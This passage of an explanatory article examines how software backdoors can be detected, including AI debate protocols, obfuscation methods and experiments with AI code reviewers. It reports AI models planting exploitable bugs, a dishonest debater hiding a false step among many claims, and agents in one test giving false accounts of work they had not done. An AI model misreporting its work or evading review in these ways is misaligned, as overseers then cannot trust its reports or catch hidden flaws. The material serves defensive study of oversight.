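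If the conjecture is true, every program without a trigger has a short string that *V* accepts. To see why, let *D* be a circuit that outputs 1 exactly when its input is a trigger for the program. We can then build a reversible circuit that takes three *n*-bit strings *x*, *y* and *z*, leaves *x* and *y* alone, and flips every bit of *z* unless *D*(*x*) = 1. If *z* starts as all zeros, it stays all zeros only if *x* is a trigger, so the new circuit has property *P* exactly when the program has no trigger. The center uses this construction to show that deciding *P* is coNP-hard, but its footnote states the last step the wrong way around.

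But *V* might accept a backdoored program too, because the 1% of circuits it may misjudge could include all the ones built this way. The center gives a reason to expect some mistakes, based on circuits that leave the first *n* bits alone and scramble the rest with no visible pattern. By the same kind of estimate, each has about a 37% chance of having property *P*. Some will have it by luck, and *V* must accept them even though the only structure to point out is the untouched bits, so it would also accept similar circuits that lack *P*. Someone planting a trigger does not choose circuits at random, so the conjecture alone would not protect the bank. The center aims to explain how trained networks behave, and it says it might change its research direction if the conjecture proved false.

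### Debates in which nobody can find the flaw

Another approach replaces the proof with an argument between two AI systems. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person judges. The debaters break a complicated claim into simpler ones until they reach one the person can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. A second AI says that one function returns the wrong value. The disagreement narrows to how a library function behaves, and then to which version of the library is installed, which the judge can look up.

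This works only if the honest debater can find the flaw. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater supports a false claim with so many steps, or such difficult ones, that neither side can tell which step is wrong. Suppose a dishonest AI argues that a program is safe by making 1,000 claims about its parts, one of which is that no seed produces the constant *y*. If someone planted a trigger, that claim is false, but the honest opponent cannot find the seed. The opponent may be sure that something is wrong but have only a one-in-1,000 chance of guessing which claim is false. If the opponent can't point to an error, a judge may conclude that the argument is sound.

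Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then chooses one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither of them can tell where the flaw is, Bob can win by giving low probabilities to many of the claims, because Alice cannot show that any particular probability is wrong.

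They prove that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice while using not much more computation than she does. An honest Alice wins if she can break her claim into solvable parts stably, meaning that small changes in the parts' probabilities do not greatly change the probability that the whole claim is true. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition by using each part's overall probability instead of its probability given the other parts.

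The stability condition is a serious restriction for program review. A program is free of backdoors only if every part of it is, so the natural argument fails if any step fails. With 1,000 independent steps that each have a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that an AI defending its code could offer many overlapping tests, so that no single one is essential. Passing them is good evidence against ordinary bugs, but tests almost never include a well-chosen backdoor trigger. If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true, so it may reject many safe programs.

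## How well reviewers find planted behavior in practice

Most software comes with no proof of how it behaves, so buyers still depend on reviewers. Reviewers have not yet had to deal with provably secure obfuscation, which is too slow to use. People who plant hidden behavior either use faster obfuscation that has no security proof, or leave the code readable and hope that nobody looks closely.

### Obfuscation in everyday use

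Software companies obfuscate programs to protect trade secrets, and malware authors do it to avoid detection. They often combine several methods:

- Renaming replaces informative names with meaningless ones, and usually removes comments too.
- Control-flow flattening cuts a program into small blocks and puts them all inside one loop, where a dispatcher chooses which block runs next.
- Opaque predicates are conditions whose outcome the programmer knows but an analysis tool cannot easily work out. For example, *x*(*x* + 1) is even for every whole number *x*, so code that runs only when it is odd never runs.
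- Mixed Boolean arithmetic complicates simple calculations by adding operations on individual bits. For example, *x* + *y* becomes (*x* XOR *y*) + 2(*x* AND *y*).
- Virtual-machine protection translates a program into instructions for an invented processor and ships it with an interpreter for them.

These methods make code tedious for people to read, but a tool may not need to read it the same way. In symbolic execution, a tool treats the input as unknown, records the condition at each branch, and uses a solver to find an input that satisfies all the conditions on a path. This can expose the payment checker's plain comparison with *s* even in flattened code with meaningless names, though the extra branches may add paths to explore and slow the tool down. A one-way function protects *s* much better than these methods do.

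Virtual machines are among the more elaborate protections, yet *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (2025) cites work that uses symbolic execution to recover the original code from its virtualized form. In *ShieldedCode*, Mo, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe conventional virtual-machine protection as laborious to design and vulnerable to automated analysis, though they are proposing an alternative to it. But most deobfuscation tools rely on hand-written rules for particular kinds of obfuscation and adapt poorly to others, according to *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026).

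### Contests to hide a key

White-box cryptography is an attempt to write encryption software that hides its secret key from people who have the code. In the public WhibOx contests, some participants submit such programs and others try to extract the keys.

In 2017, participants submitted 94 programs for the widely used cipher AES, and attackers broke them all. Only 13 lasted more than a day, and the best lasted 28 days. The total overstates how weak the defenses were, since 37 of the programs were standard implementations with no protection. But a fully automated attack also broke 13 programs that did have protection. It records the values a program computes as it encrypts many inputs and checks which guesses about the key would explain them, so the attacker does not have to understand the code.

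The 2021 contest used digital signatures instead, and attackers broke every program within two days. The organizers repeated the task in a fourth contest, WhibOx (2024).

Hiding a key is harder than hiding a trigger. An encryption program uses its key on every input, so an attacker can observe the key's effects as often as they like. A backdoor can stay inactive until it receives its trigger, so a reviewer without the trigger can't observe it running. These contests therefore do not show that a reviewer could recover a trigger protected by a good one-way function.

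### Language models and obfuscated programs

Language models can also help reverse obfuscation. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* tested nine models on obfuscated C and C++ programs, made from 2,092 originals by applying up to six kinds of obfuscation at once. With all six applied, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 63% for similarity in meaning to the original code, compared with 58% for a model trained specifically for deobfuscation. A score of 63% doesn't mean that 63% of the recovered programs were correct. The models are several generations old.

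*Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) predicted that AI agents would probably fail on obfuscated programs. The French security company Quarkslab got a more complicated result in a test described in *Defeating AI-assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to*. It gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 a series of increasingly protected programs and asked them to recover hidden text. The protections included flattening, opaque predicates and mixed Boolean arithmetic.

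The agents usually located the encrypted text and its decoding routine, copied the routine into a script, and ran it. On protected code, this took about 45 minutes on average. They never undid any of the obfuscation. In one case, an agent found that the result of a tangled formula did not depend on its input, so the agent could skip the rest of the program and calculate the answer directly.

This works because the program contains everything needed to decode the text. It would not have worked on Gauss, whose decryption key depends on names found on the target's computer.

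Some of the agents' reports were false. One agent found a list of answers that Quarkslab had left in its workspace by mistake, and described a decryption it had never performed. Another delivered a script that was supposed to run the program's decoder but only printed the answer. In a separate test, an agent concluded that a harmless program was a backdoor because the program checked whether anyone was analyzing it. A bank should not accept an agent's account of a backdoor without evidence, such as a trigger that works on the original program.

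### Bugs planted in source code

The largest recent experiment used readable source code. In *CyberDual* (October 2026), Yang, Lee and colleagues had six AI models plant bugs in 14 widely used C and C++ libraries while doing ordinary maintenance. The bugs were memory errors that a specially made input could exploit, and 1,088 of them came with a working exploit. Three AI reviewers then received the changed code without the exploit and had to find and repair the bug. Yang and colleagues counted a bug as caught only if the exploit no longer worked after the repair.

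OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol caught 91% of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88%, and Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85%. Only 28 bugs, or 2.6%, got past all three. The experiment did not measure how often the reviewers rejected harmless changes or whether the repaired code still worked, so a reviewer could have scored well by deleting too much.

Sonnet 5 missed far more bugs when it had more code to review. It missed about 2% in the simplest setting, where it reviewed a single change, and 24% when it reviewed a history of 50 to 199 changes. The tasks in the two settings differed, so Yang and colleagues also tested Sonnet 5 twice on the same 143 bugs. It missed 20% with the full history and 10% when it saw only the altered changes and those that depended on them. In more than a third of its misses in long histories, Sonnet 5 never looked at any of the planted lines.

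Reviewers missed these bugs through inattention. The code was readable, and another reviewer often found what the first had missed. GPT-6-Sol, for example, caught 69% of the bugs that Sonnet 5 missed. The planters did not use provably secure obfuscation, so theorems about undetectable backdoors don't apply here, and a 91% detection rate does not contradict them.

Reviewers already had an advantage on short programs in early 2025. In an experiment from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), one model added a backdoor to a Python program from a coding competition, and another looked for it. Even the strongest planters did not succeed significantly more than half the time against the weakest reviewers. A planter also lost if the backdoor did not work or the program failed its original tests, so the reviewers' win rate is not exactly a detection rate.

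### Right verdict, wrong reason

A reviewer can reject a dangerous change without noticing what is dangerous about it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, using code changes that removed a security check or omitted a necessary one. They made most of these changes by undoing all or part of a real security fix, and used the complete fixes to measure false alarms.

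Their own review system, running on GPT-5.5, blocked 43 of 63 dangerous changes (68%) and 5 of 50 harmless ones (10%). With DeepSeek v4-pro, it blocked 49 dangerous changes (78%) and 4 harmless ones (8%).

On a partly different set of 31 dangerous changes, the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit blocked 24 but identified the dangerous flaw in only 16. The gap was largest for the 14 changes in which a necessary check was missing, so no line of code was visibly wrong. CodeRabbit blocked 9 of these and identified the flaw in 3. If the programmer fixes only the reported problem, the dangerous flaw may still be there when the change is resubmitted. Detection rates based only on whether the reviewer blocked a change can therefore overstate how well it finds flaws.

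### Backdoors in compiled programs

Compiled programs are harder to review than source code because they have lost most of its names and structure. In February 2026, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues described a test called BinaryAudit in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. They planted backdoors in open-source network servers, compiled them and removed the remaining names. AI agents with standard reverse-engineering tools had to say whether each program had a backdoor and, in most tasks, where it was. The backdoors were not heavily obfuscated, and Grabowski and colleagues expected a skilled human analyst to find them fairly easily.

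Claude Opus 4.6 found 49% of the planted backdoors. Across the models tested, 28% of the answers about clean programs reported a problem that did not exist. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* also reports later results for 26 models. In those results, Gemini 3.1 Pro also found 49%, with false alarms on 17% of clean programs, and GPT-5.2 Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, found 46% with no false alarms. Much stronger models have come out since, so these rates probably understate what AI reviewers can do now.

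One backdoor, seven lines long in the source, ran text from a network message as a command. Opus 4.6 found the right function and detected that it ran commands, but classified this as a normal feature of the server without checking where the commands came from. Quesma reports that 21 of the 26 models, including Opus 4.6, failed every time on a lightly obfuscated version of this backdoor. The older Opus 4.5 did best, with a 67% success rate.

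The agents also missed an unobfuscated backdoor in a program for remote logins. A single assignment marked the user as logged in after a wrong password. Quesma lists at least 15 models that never found it, including Opus 4.5. An analyst who asked what happens after a wrong password would have a good chance of finding it.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

A reviewer who trusts the previous version of a program can concentrate on what has changed. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that does this without a language model. Lily uses fuzzing, a technique that runs a program on many automatically generated inputs and builds on those that reach code that earlier inputs did not reach. It raises an alarm if an input makes the new version, but not the old one, request an unusual combination of services from the operating system.

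Researchers tested Lily on 13 open-source programs, using both real and artificial backdoors and ten minutes of fuzzing per run. It detected the backdoors in 90% of runs on individual changes and 83% of runs on complete releases, with false-alarm rates of 0.2% and 4.3% respectively.

One of the real backdoors, in the file server vsFTPd, gave control of the computer to anyone who logged in with a username containing ":)". Lily narrowed 1,407 changed lines to the seven that a person needed to read.

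A two-character trigger has only 65,536 possibilities, so fuzzing can find it quickly. Kokkonis and colleagues acknowledge that cryptographic checks, such as those in the 2024 backdoor in the compression software XZ Utils, can keep a fuzzer from activating a backdoor. Even if Lily found the payment checker's trigger, the trigger might not raise an alarm, because accepting an invalid file may use the same operating-system services as accepting a valid one.

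None of these experiments tested human reviewers. Kokkonis and colleagues write that people found past backdoors in open-source software through a mix of manual inspection and chance. An engineer found the XZ Utils backdoor while investigating slow logins.

### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose one program in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a reviewer flags 90% of programs with backdoors and 5% of clean programs. Out of 100,000 programs, the reviewer flags 90 of the 100 with backdoors and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged programs, or about 1.8%, have a backdoor.

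The same effect is well known in medicine. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) gives the example of a 99% accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

In the bank's example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be correct. At Lily's false-alarm rate of 0.2% on individual changes, 31% would be correct. Grabowski and colleagues want a rate below 0.001%, which would make about 99% correct.

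Most experiments are too small to measure such low rates. Even if a reviewer raised no false alarms on 50 clean programs, its true false-alarm rate could easily be several percent. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.09%, it would have to review about 3,300 clean programs without a false alarm.

A reviewer who raises many false alarms can still be useful if each one is quick to check. A person can check a warning about seven lines of source in a few minutes, while a vague warning about a 40-megabyte program could take days. Alarms are quickest to check when they come with a working trigger. If a one-way function protects the trigger, the reviewer cannot supply one, and someone has to judge the suspicious code itself.

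The 90% detection rate is also an average over the backdoors in a test. Someone planting a real one would try to choose a kind that reviewers usually miss, so the bank should expect a lower rate against a skilled opponent.

### Requiring code to be readable

A bank could require that all code written for it, including code written by AI, be simple enough to review. It could ask for short functions and small changes, and forbid encrypted data, unexplained constants and code that the program generates as it runs. It would reject anything unreadable as suspect.

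This would not stop anyone from planting a bug that looks like an honest mistake. Yang and colleagues planted their bugs in readable code, and each reviewer still missed between 9% and 15% of them. The bank can miss fewer by using several reviewers and giving them less to read at a time, but more reviewers would not help against a backdoor hidden by provable obfuscation.

The experiments do not show how much readability helps. Reviewers did much better on source code than on compiled programs, but the models, the tasks and the scoring also differed. A fair test would give the same reviewers the same backdoors in simple and complicated versions of one program.

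There also appears to be little direct evidence about the downsides of a readability rule. The rule need not make programs much slower, because it applies to the source code and a compiler can still optimize the machine code. Grabowski and colleagues point out that compilers already reorganize programs in ways that make them faster but harder to read. The bank would still have to do the compiling itself.

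Other drawbacks are harder to avoid. Some fast routines depend on intricate code written by hand, and some vendors won't reveal their source. The rule would exclude both unless the bank made exceptions, which a dishonest vendor could also use. It would exclude neural networks entirely. Simplifying existing code also takes work. AI systems can do much of it, but they may introduce errors that go unnoticed unless someone verifies that the new version computes the same function.

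The bank also can't rely on an automatic readability score. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* uses one called Halstead complexity, which counts the operations in code and the values they act on to estimate how hard the code is to understand. The single assignment that let users log in with a wrong password would barely change that score.
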